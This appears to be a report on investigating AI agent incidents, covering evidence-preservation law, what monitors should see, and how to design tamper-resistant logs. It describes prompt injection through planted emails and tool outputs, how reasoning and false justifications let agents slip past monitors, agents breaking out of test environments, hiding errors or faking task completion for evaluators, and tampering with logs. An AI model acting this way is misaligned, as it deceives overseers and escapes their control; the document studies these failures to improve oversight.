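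A prolonged failure to preserve records can come to look intentional. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling against Cincinnati Insurance Company in its years-long litigation with a drug distributor over opioid claims. In more than ten years, the insurer never suspended automatic deletion for most of the relevant policies, even after the court ordered it to produce documents. The court found this deliberate and ordered the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the insurer. It did not strike out the insurer's defences, because enough other evidence survived.

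Losing the record of what an agent read is a particular problem for claimants, who may have to prove that the record would have supported their case. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* reports a 2025 ruling about lost logs from an AI tool at the New York Times. The court found the logs irrelevant and cited an earlier decision that a party seeking sanctions must show that the lost material would have supported its claim. The supplier could hardly show this, because it never saw the inbox. The committee note instead lets judges decide who must prove harm. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) suggests that courts may find harm more readily when AI records disappear, because those records can reveal decisions that final documents do not.

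The record may also be on another company's server. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) explains that a company may have to preserve data held by an AI vendor if the company has the legal right or practical ability to obtain it. The paper advises companies to mention prompts, outputs and chat logs in their preservation notices. For an agent, the notice should also mention tool outputs and retrieved pages, or the text that prompted the action could still be lost.

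### The EU's presumption of a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including AI software, whether or not they were at fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Courts must keep disclosure necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Article 10 normally requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if:

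- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

According to the preamble, a product breaks such a rule if it lacks a legally required means of logging. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

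None of this would help the supplier in the contract case. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for injury, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. In the preamble, the European Union distinguishes the destruction of data from a leak and excludes claims based only on economic loss or a breach of privacy. The supplier would need another legal basis, such as a contract.

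But suppose a family uses the same assistant at home, and it deletes their only copies of their photographs after reading an email. They could claim the cost of recovering the photographs and ask the manufacturer for the observation record. Even if the record contained a planted instruction, the manufacturer's liability would not be reduced if a defect also contributed to the loss, and weak protection against attacks can itself be a defect. If the model's developer supplied the model as a component, it could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the manufacturer's instructions to the developer. To prove this, the developer would need the system prompt and other design records.

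The two systems treat the same gap differently:

| What happened to the log | Supplier's case under Rule 37 | Family's case under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it but refuses to hand it over | The judge can order disclosure and, if the company disobeys, treat the disputed facts as established | The court presumes a defect |
| Routine deletion removed it before anyone could foresee a claim | No measures under 37(e) | The company has nothing to disclose, so the family needs one of the other presumptions |
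| The company carelessly let deletion run after a complaint | Measures to repair the harm, but no presumption about the contents | Unclear, because the directive does not mention destroyed evidence |
| The company deleted it to keep it from the claimant | The jury may have to presume that it was unfavourable | Also unclear, though a court might treat this as a failure to disclose |
| The product could not record what the agent read | Probably no measures, because nobody lost a record | The court presumes a defect if the law required that logging |

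### Presuming against whoever controlled the log

A broader presumption would cover most of the unclear cases. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), an independent report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed that producers build in logging where this is proportionate. In a passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, the report adds that if the log is missing, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, courts should presume whatever the log would have proved, unless the defendant rebuts this.

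There is a strong case for presuming against an agent's operator when the record is missing. The operator can store what the agent reads far more easily than a victim can reconstruct it. Without this presumption, the operator may also gain by storing nothing, since nobody could then disprove its claim that the agent followed a planted instruction.

The US committee note gives the main counterargument, that the careless loss of a record reveals nothing about what it contained. This is right, and it matches the earlier calculation, in which a missing message counted against the assistant only if harmful assistants lose more records. But a presumption can allocate costs fairly without being good evidence of what happened. The EU preamble defends its presumption for undisclosed evidence partly as an incentive to comply. A court could reasonably make the operator pay for keeping no log. An investigator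 should not conclude from the missing log that the inbox contained no planted instruction, because that would shift the blame to the agent without evidence.

Privacy law complicates the rule because it may require a company to delete the text. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for their deletion or privacy laws might require it. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), this obligation ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the magistrate judge answered the privacy objection by citing the removal of identifying details and a protective order. Mealey's *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs,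 Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the decision.

These rulings show that privacy does not automatically override a duty to preserve or disclose records. They are less helpful for single incidents, where the identifying details may be the evidence. Removing email addresses from the contract log, for example, could hide the planted address. A company that deleted text because a law required it, and can show which law and when, should not face a presumption for that text. It should still have to explain why it deleted anything the law allowed it to keep.

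Small operators may lack the money to store everything, or may depend on a platform that doesn't give them the full input. Under the US committee note, judges should consider a party's resources and accept cheaper methods that work nearly as well. The expert group would also take cost and technical feasibility into account. These allowances are sensible, but being small should not by itself excuse an operator. A two-person company that turned off free logging had more control over the missing record than a large customer whose vendor refused to provide logs.

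The fairest rule would therefore presume against a party only if it could have kept the record at reasonable cost and had reason to expect that somebody would need it. The presumption should cover only what the record would have settled, and the party should be able to rebut it with other evidence. In the contract case, an operator that chose not to store tool outputs would have to pay as if there had been no planted instruction, unless it could show that there was one, for example with the original email or a matching attack on another customer.

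### A verdict graded by the surviving record

An investigator's report should state separately what prompted the action, how much the agent was at fault, and which people are responsible. Missing observations mostly affect the first two findings. If the operator's settings let the assistant send attachments to any address without asking, the investigator can criticise that choice without knowing which message prompted the email.

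| What survives | What the investigator may write | Example | What the investigator may not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observations | What prompted the action and, if reruns or similar evidence support it, the agent's grade of fault | "A planted line prompted the email. In reruns without it, the assistant sent nothing." | That the agent had an aim of its own, unless the action persists without any instruction that explains it |
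| Partial observations | The remaining explanations, with a probability for each and the assumptions behind it | "The missing message probably asked for the contract. This assumes that about 3% of messages do." | A single cause, unless the surviving text rules out the others |
| Actions alone | What the agent did, and which explanations the pattern of actions makes more or less likely | "The assistant emailed the contract to an outside address. The log does not show why." | That the agent acted with purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence |
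| Outside traces only | What happened to the victim, and any signs of automation | "An outsider obtained the supplier's prices, possibly from an automated email." | Who ran the agent or what it was for, unless another record identifies them |

Even a full record of what the agent observed may not be enough to grade fault. The model may no longer run, as in the Hugging Face case, or the inputs may be consistent with two motives, as in the shutdown experiments. The report should then describe the most likely motive and the evidence for it without treating it as established. If a presumption affected the outcome, the report should state that in a separate sentence, since "The operator is liable because it kept no log" is a different finding from "The assistant received no planted instruction".

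Each verdict should also name the missing record most likely to change it, who last controlled that record, and when and why it disappeared. If only the agent's actions are available, the contract report might state that the operator's system deleted the extracted text of 14 messages after 30 days, and that the originals may still be in the user's mailbox.

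## Choosing what a live monitor is shown

A live monitor has to judge an agent's actions as they happen, so it can't wait weeks for missing records as an investigator can. Its designer therefore has to choose in advance which parts of the transcript the monitor will read. In some tests, monitors did better when they saw less of the transcript.

A monitor, which is usually another language model, can pass a harmful action (a wrong acquittal) or flag a harmless one (a wrong accusation). The table shows typical mistakes for four views, using variations on the contract case. Each view also includes the user's request.

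| What the monitor reads | Typical wrong acquittal | Typical wrong accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The user asked the assistant to send the lawyer a contract, and it took the address from a forged email | The real lawyer asked for the contract in an email the monitor cannot see |
| Actions and chain of thought | The assistant writes that the address is the lawyer's, and the monitor believes it | The assistant writes about the risk of a leak, then sends only the summary |
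| Actions and tool outputs | A planted line says the user has approved the email, and the monitor believes it | The inbox contains a planted line, which the assistant ignored |
| Everything | The assistant explains away a warning, and the monitor accepts the explanation although it can read the warning itself | Alarming text appears somewhere in a long transcript but had no effect on the assistant |

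### Hiding tool outputs on purpose

Text that hijacks an agent can also mislead a monitor that reads it. If the monitor in the contract case never sees the planted line, it only has to compare a request for a summary with an email that sends a contract to a stranger.

Anthropic uses this approach in the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool outputs because they are the main route for planted instructions. It also removes everything else the agent writes, so that the agent cannot influence the classifier with false justifications, such as a claim that the user had implicitly agreed.

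A separate program scans the tool outputs and warns the agent when one looks like an attempt to hijack it. This program reads any planted text but cannot approve actions, which is the job of a classifier that never sees that text.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it takes too much initiative, makes an honest mistake, follows a planted instruction or pursues a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the right response to all four, so the classifier does not need to identify which one applies. In the contract case, it would probably block the email whether the lawyer or a thief had asked for it, which would cause a short delay if the request was genuine.

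The narrow view also has drawbacks. If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the number in a search result or made it up. When one agent delegates work to a second, its instruction appears in the second agent's transcript where the user's message would normally be, so a task the user never requested looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates.

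Anthropic tried other views before settling on this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching agents that had overstepped their instructions. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear which addition contributed more to the decline. When the classifier was shown only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

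### How often auto mode is wrong

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter outputs yes or no and errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower check, which gets the same text but generates reasoning before its decision.

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | Misses a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
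| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Showing the classifier more might not have prevented these mistakes, because it already had the user's words and misinterpreted them.

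The 0.4% false positive rate is low enough for everyday use, but most blocks could still be mistaken if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A block would therefore be weak evidence that an agent had done anything wrong, and even weaker evidence that it meant to.

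People reviewing the same kind of action often do worse, because they stop paying attention. When Claude Code asks users for permission, they say yes 93% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August 2026. The website Hyrax reports that in a test of 1,053 dangerous commands, human testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

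### The Claude break-ins under different views

After the Claude break-ins, Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts to see what they would have caught. One was an offline monitor, which reviews actions after they happen and normally reads everything, including the chain of thought. Anthropic also tested this monitor without the chain of thought on two of the incidents.

| Incident | Offline monitor, reading everything | Offline monitor, without chain of thought | Auto mode |
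|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would have blocked 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Not reported | Would have blocked 55% |
| Research model | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing | Would have blocked 7% |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify its actions as allowed. Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When shown the model's actions without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half of them.

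The research model's transcript gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged the incident because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had harmed a real company. Without the reasoning, the harm was hard to detect from the transcript. A monitor that never reads chains of thought would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the research model, so there is a good case for running the offline monitor both with and without them and reviewing whatever either version flags. This would roughly double the cost and add false alarms.

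Auto mode did poorly on the research model for a different reason. The run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and auto mode's instructions tell the classifier not to block those. Anthropic's specialised cyber classifiers would have stopped all three attacks, but they would have stopped ordinary exercises too, so Anthropic leaves them off during security tests. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the task instructions described offensive hacking. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without those instructions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many before the model reached the public internet.

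Anthropic also has newer live monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and these reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. Anthropic built them for this kind of failure, so their design may explain their success as much as what they are shown does. Testing them on known incidents also doesn't measure how often they would interrupt harmless work. Auto mode and the offline monitor differ in their instructions as well as in what they are shown, so the clearest evidence about the effect of what a monitor is shown comes from running the offline monitor with and without the chain of thought.

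### What the chain of thought adds

OpenAI reads its agents' chains of thought to detect cheating and other misbehaviour. It proposed this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), partly because agents were finding tricks too complex for people to check by hand. Mohammadi (2026) reports in *trajectory-judge* that OpenAI found monitors that read chains of thought can far outperform monitors of actions and outputs.

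This need not conflict with Anthropic's experience with auto mode, because the two companies' monitors check for different things. The auto mode classifier checks whether the user permitted an action, and sending private data to a stranger looks wrong whatever the agent was thinking. OpenAI also wants to know why a model acted, which the action often does not reveal. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose.

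*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model monitorable if a monitor can predict something about its behaviour from its reasoning. Prediction can fail because the reasoning omits the relevant information or because the monitor cannot understand the reasoning. The reasoning does not have to be complete. If a model multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation. This standard is looser than the four conditions for a faithful explanation described earlier, and more practical for a live monitor.

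Some of the tests in this work make the same kind of comparison as the replay experiments. Researchers run a model 30 times with a cue, such as a hint towards a wrong answer, and 30 times without it. The monitor has to detect the behaviour that the cue caused. If the cue has no effect, the behaviour will still be more common with the cue about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an effect that does not exist. Guan and colleagues found that this explained an apparent fall in monitorability during one model's training. They now use 60% of the runs to check whether the cue has an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor.

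*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests monitors on looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times before writing each word and so can do more of their thinking unseen. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse than monitors that saw the chain of thought or all messages. On one legal task, the action-only score for a small model fell from 93% to 32% as the number of loops rose from four to eight, but a larger model's score stayed above 95%.

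The chain of thought may also become less useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "fragile opportunity" for safety. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs, which are how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue. Designers should therefore avoid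 relying on reasoning alone.

### Judging only the result

Some companies check only the user's request and the agent's final reply, which is less than any of the four views contains. Mohammadi tested this kind of check on a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled refund requests correctly, and Mohammadi then changed one step, for example by paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. This produced 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 correct ones.

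Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags were no evidence of a fault. The useful measure is the difference between the two rates, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, and it was zero for all four types.

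The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, flagging all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions also mattered. When the model saw every step but had to report only faults in the reply, its paired discrimination on these fault types fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

Even the judge that checked every step often failed to check the final reply against those steps. In 50 runs, the reply included an invented promise or claim, such as that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. These inventions came in four wordings. The judge caught one wording all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A designer who wants a monitor to verify the reply should probably make that a separate task.

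The advantage was much less clear when a language model, rather than a script, ran the desk. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these and 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The judge that checked every step flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. All 13 faults involved stopping too early, which tends to show in the reply, and the checker could not detect two of the six types of fault. A reply-only judge can therefore catch some common failures, but it cannot detect a broken procedure that leaves the reply unchanged.

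### Training with evaluators who see only part of what happened

A narrow view can also change how an agent behaves if its training rewards whatever looks good in that view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. Earlier theorists had assumed these people saw everything relevant.

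In their main example, an assistant tries to install software, fails and hides the error message. The evaluator sees a clean log and does not know whether the assistant did nothing or concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators score what they believe happened:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here s is what the assistant did, o is what the evaluator saw, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to each possible version of events s′. G is the true value of each version, and G_obs is the score that training rewards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doing nothing is worth 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. If the evaluator sees a clean log and thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, the score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. This is higher than the −1 for a visible failure, so training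 teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding a failure would stop scoring higher than showing it only if the evaluator thought a clean log had at least a 50% chance of concealing one.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification when it sacrifices real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that when the same events always look the same to the evaluator, an agent that maximises G_obs without being truly optimal must do one or both. The proof does not require an intention to deceive, so an investigator who finds that an agent hid an error should consider whether its training rewarded clean logs.

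Experiments have found similar behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes one from 2017 in which evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. In a 2024 experiment, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, making it look as though the model had completed a checklist. In another, models misled people with limited time or expertise about the quality of answers and computer programs.

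Lang and Forré propose estimating what the evaluator believed happened and applying the feedback to that belief. If an evaluator praised a robot hand because they thought it was holding a ball, training should reward holding the ball. This works fully only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the cases they see to separate the qualities they care about. The work is theoretical, and nobody has a complete list of those qualities. For now, it is safer to show evaluators more of what happened, or to avoid training on judgements they cannot make reliably.

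### Matching the view to the deployment

The right view depends on what the monitor has to decide and how quickly.

| Deployment | What the monitor should see | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that reads strangers' text and can send, delete or pay | The user's requests and the actions, with a separate scanner for tool outputs | Planted text cannot persuade the monitor, and the user can overrule a mistaken block |
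| Security testing and other work where harmful actions look normal | Actions, tool outputs and a list of permitted systems | The target often matters more than the type of action |
| Long internal runs that staff can review later | Everything in one pass, and everything except the chain of thought in another | Reasoning exposed the research model but excused Mythos 5 |
| Customer service with a fixed procedure | Every step and tool output, with a separate check of the final reply | A correct-looking reply can hide a skipped step |
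| Training in which evaluators' scores shape the model | As much of what happened as evaluators can reliably assess, without directly rewarding or penalising the chain of thought | A narrow view rewards appearances, and pressure on the reasoning could make it less informative |

A large deployment can combine several of these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that run from probes of a model's activations through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation to a human response. A designer could similarly run a narrow monitor that uses little compute on every action and send whatever it flags to a monitor with a wider view. The wider monitor should also receive a random sample of the runs that the narrow one passed, so that the designer can learn what the narrow one misses.

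## Deciding what to log

A live monitor sometimes does better when it reads less of the transcript, but the operator still has reason to store the rest, since an investigator can skip irrelevant text and has no way to recover text that wasn't kept. The operator has to choose what to keep before anything goes wrong, without knowing which explanation people will later dispute.

The idea of recording a machine's inputs for investigators is older than language-model agents. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states.

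### The fields an investigator needs

For a language-model agent, the most important field to log is the exact input to the model at each step, in its original order and form. This input combines the system prompt, emails and tool outputs into one sequence, so the log should also include the source of each part.

| Field | Explanation that nobody can test without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model input at each step | The agent misread its situation, for example because a warning in the user's window never reached it |
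| System prompt and tool descriptions | The operator had given a standing order, or someone had planted an instruction in a tool's description |
| Retrieved text and tool outputs | A planted instruction or false information prompted the action |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent assigned the task |
| Memory reads, with the author and date of each note | An old note from the user or an attacker prompted the action |
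| Summaries that replace earlier context, and the text they replaced | The agent had lost a warning, so it did not consciously disregard it |
| Model version and settings | The agent would have acted the same way without the instruction, which only reruns can show |
| Approvals, including what the user saw when approving | The user had permitted the action |
| Time of each reading and action | A particular message prompted the action, which is possible only if the agent read it first |

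The table leaves out the agent's actions and reasoning because most transcripts already contain them. An investigator who suspects the agent had its own aim needs nearly every field.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar list. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training and the system prompt), contextual factors (such as a planted instruction) and cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. It also marks which records help identify each kind of cause.

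In their scheme, information from outside sources helps only with contextual factors, which seems too narrow. An investigator has to read a web page to tell whether an agent misunderstood it. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic could show that the model had misjudged the evidence only because the company still had the tool outputs.

Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. For example, screenshots of an agent's browser may not show that the user accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session. A monitor that doesn't know this might conclude that the agent shared the data on its own initiative.

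Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It closely resembles the contract case. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a trusted request, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The public advisories don't contain enough detail to show which. To find out, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs.

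### What complete storage costs

An agent's input grows at every step because it includes everything that came before. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and each adds 4 KB of text. Storing only the additions takes

1,000 × 4 KB = 4,000 KB, or 4 MB

Storing the full input at every step means saving 4 KB at step 1, 8 KB at step 2 and so on up to 4,000 KB:

4 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 4 KB × 500,500 ≈ 2 GB

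The second method takes 500 times as much space and preserves almost the same information. For an operator that has 10,000 such runs a day and keeps logs for 180 days, the first method takes 7.2 TB and the second takes 3,600 TB. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs $144 a month with the first method and $72,000 with the second. An operator that says complete logging is too expensive may be basing that on the cost of the second method.

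Storing only additions works as long as nothing leaves the context. When a summary replaces earlier text, the record must include the summary and mark exactly which text it replaced. Otherwise an investigator will rebuild an input that the model never received. If a 20 KB summary replaced the context each time it reached 800 KB, this would happen five times in the example run, and the summaries would add only 100 KB to the 4 MB. Because the context would no longer grow without limit, full inputs would take about 400 MB.

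To check the reconstruction, the operator can also store a *hash* of each full input, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. A hash made with SHA-256, a widely used method, takes 32 bytes, so 1,000 of them add 32 KB. If the rebuilt input has the same hash as the original, the investigator knows the reconstruction is exact.

### Full text, hashes, labels and samples

Some operators will not want to keep all this text, even if it is cheap. They have several alternatives:

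| What the operator keeps | What an investigator can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read it, search it and rerun the agent | It may contain passwords, private messages and trade secrets |
| Hashes only | Confirm that a surviving copy is the text the agent received | They are no help if no copy survives |
| Origin labels only | See that an address came from an email and not from the user | They can't distinguish the lawyer's email from a thief's forgery |
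| Full text for a random sample of runs | Estimate how often something happens | The sample probably leaves out the run in dispute |
| Sealed full text, which nobody can open alone | Everything that full text allows, once the keyholders agree | A keyholder may refuse or lose the key |

Origin labels are also useful while an agent is running. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates trusted observations, such as the user's request and the operator's policy, from external ones, such as documents and tool outputs. In its example, the user wants a bill paid into account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C instead. The agent can take the amount from the invoice but must take the recipient from the user. The system learns to judge actions using these labels, and no rival defence beat it on both security and usefulness in any of four tasks.

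Yan and colleagues treat anything the agent writes after reading external text as external too. This is sensible for a live defence, since a planted line can survive in the agent's own summary, but in a long run it gives almost everything the same label. For an investigator, the log should identify the email or page behind each passage and list every source behind a summary.

Sampling suits questions about rates, such as how many messages in an inbox contain instructions. But if an operator keeps only 10% of its runs, there is a 90% chance that it has discarded the run with the leaked contract. It would be better to keep every run for a short time, and to keep a run longer if the agent sent, deleted or paid for something. The operator should also keep a random sample of the other runs. Otherwise investigators will have few harmless runs for comparison, as with METR's first set of transcripts.

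### How a hash chain reveals changes

A *hash chain* shows whether anyone has altered a log. The program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fₖ = H(fₖ₋₁, entryₖ)

Here fₖ is the fingerprint of entry k and H is the hash function. A real hash is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of characters in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is set to 0. Later, someone removes a planted 90-character line from the second entry.

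| Entry | Characters | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant opens a message | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2. The text of the message | 445, or 355 after the edit | 57 | 67 |
| 3. The assistant emails the contract | 80 | 79 | 49 |

The third entry is the same as before, but its fingerprint has changed because it depends on the second entry. An investigator who holds only the original final number, 79, can tell that someone changed the log. The toy method would miss an edit that kept the length the same, but with SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint.

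Anyone who controls the whole log could edit an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, or delete entries from the end. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to someone else, such as a customer or an auditor. The only entries a forger could then change undetected are those added since the last copy was sent.

A hash can't restore a lost document. A 4 KB entry has 32,000 bits and a SHA-256 hash has 256, so on average 2^31,744 different entries of that size share each hash. But if the original email is still in the user's mailbox, the investigator can extract its text, hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. A match is very strong evidence that the assistant received exactly that text, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it received something else, because a newer version of the extraction software might add a single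 space, which would change the hash.

A plain hash doesn't keep an entry private if its contents can be guessed. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone with the hash can hash both words and see which one matches. The same method works for phone numbers and many email addresses. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

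A hash chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the program wrote it, but a false entry also gets a valid hash. Some of the OpenAI transcripts contained tool records that were already false, which a chain would have preserved unchanged. The recording therefore has to happen where the agent can't interfere with it.

The harness, the program that assembles each input and carries out the model's tool calls, is a natural place to log what the agent observed. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practical guide from a technology website, recommends saving the input just before each model call, when all of it is in one place. The harness should send the copy to storage where it can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The people who review the log should use separate credentials. The agent should have no tool that reaches this storage, because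 it could use that tool to alter the log.

The harness should run outside the environment that the agent controls. An agent that can run commands on the same machine, under the same account, may be able to edit the logging program before the program records anything. Estimating how complete the log is requires a second record to compare it with, which a separate gateway can provide by also recording the traffic between the harness and the model.

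The agent could still tamper with a tool to make it return false output. The log would correctly record what the agent read, which is what matters for judging its beliefs, but the investigator would need the tool server's records to learn that the output was false.

Operators also have to decide what the agent may do when logging fails. If the agent continues, some of its actions will be missing from the record, and if it stops, a full disk can halt everyone's work. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep reading and drafting, but block it from sending, deleting or paying until logging works again.

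### What logging software records by default

Standard tools fall well short of this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development in April 2026, set out what software should report about each call to an AI model. By default, they leave out instructions, inputs and outputs because the text is often sensitive and large.

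An operator that used the default settings for the contract assistant would know which model ran, roughly how many tokens it read and wrote, and that it called the email tool. The operator would not have the recipient's address or the attachment, because logging tool arguments is also optional. This is less information than the bare action log the contract case started with.

Even when an operator turns on the recording of retrieved documents, OpenTelemetry's conventions call for only an identifier and a relevance score for each. The identifier is enough to recover what the agent read unless someone has since edited the document and the document store doesn't keep old versions. Recording the model's input messages would normally capture the retrieved text, but OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten long messages, and the part it cuts could contain a planted instruction.

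For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the main log. Software that supports this kind of upload should upload every call, even if the main log keeps only a sample. An operator that follows this advice can have nearly everything an investigator needs, but has to set this up deliberately.

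Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a logging system that deliberately leaves the text out. Elastic, which sells log-search software, wanted a record of what AI programming agents did on its employees' computers. It logged every tool call using hooks, which are points at which the programming tool Cursor runs an outside program. In about two months it recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines.

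The log Elastic describes contains commands, file names and tool names, but no file contents, prompts or model responses. An analyst can use it to find out, for example, which agents opened a file of security keys last week. Elastic accepts that "intent stays out of frame" and that an agent controlled by a planted instruction would be visible only through its actions.

The missing file contents are a serious gap because the agents read files about four times as often as they ran commands. If an agent read a project's instructions and then downloaded malicious software, the log would show both events but not whether the instructions included the download. Elastic could narrow the gap without storing file contents by logging each file's version number, which an investigator could use to look up the text if the repository keeps old versions.

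The log is also open to tampering. On a Mac, the computer's owner can edit the file before Elastic collects it, and an agent may be able to as well because it runs under the owner's account. Elastic relies partly on noticing when an active machine stops sending events, which would catch an agent that turned logging off but not one that changed a single line. By default, Cursor lets the agent continue when the logging program fails.

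### How long the text survives

If the operator keeps nothing, the company that runs the model may still have a copy, but usually not for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a usage policy violation. Darinor reports that OpenAI's default for developers was 30 days in September 2026. Both companies have offered approved customers zero retention, under which they normally store nothing.

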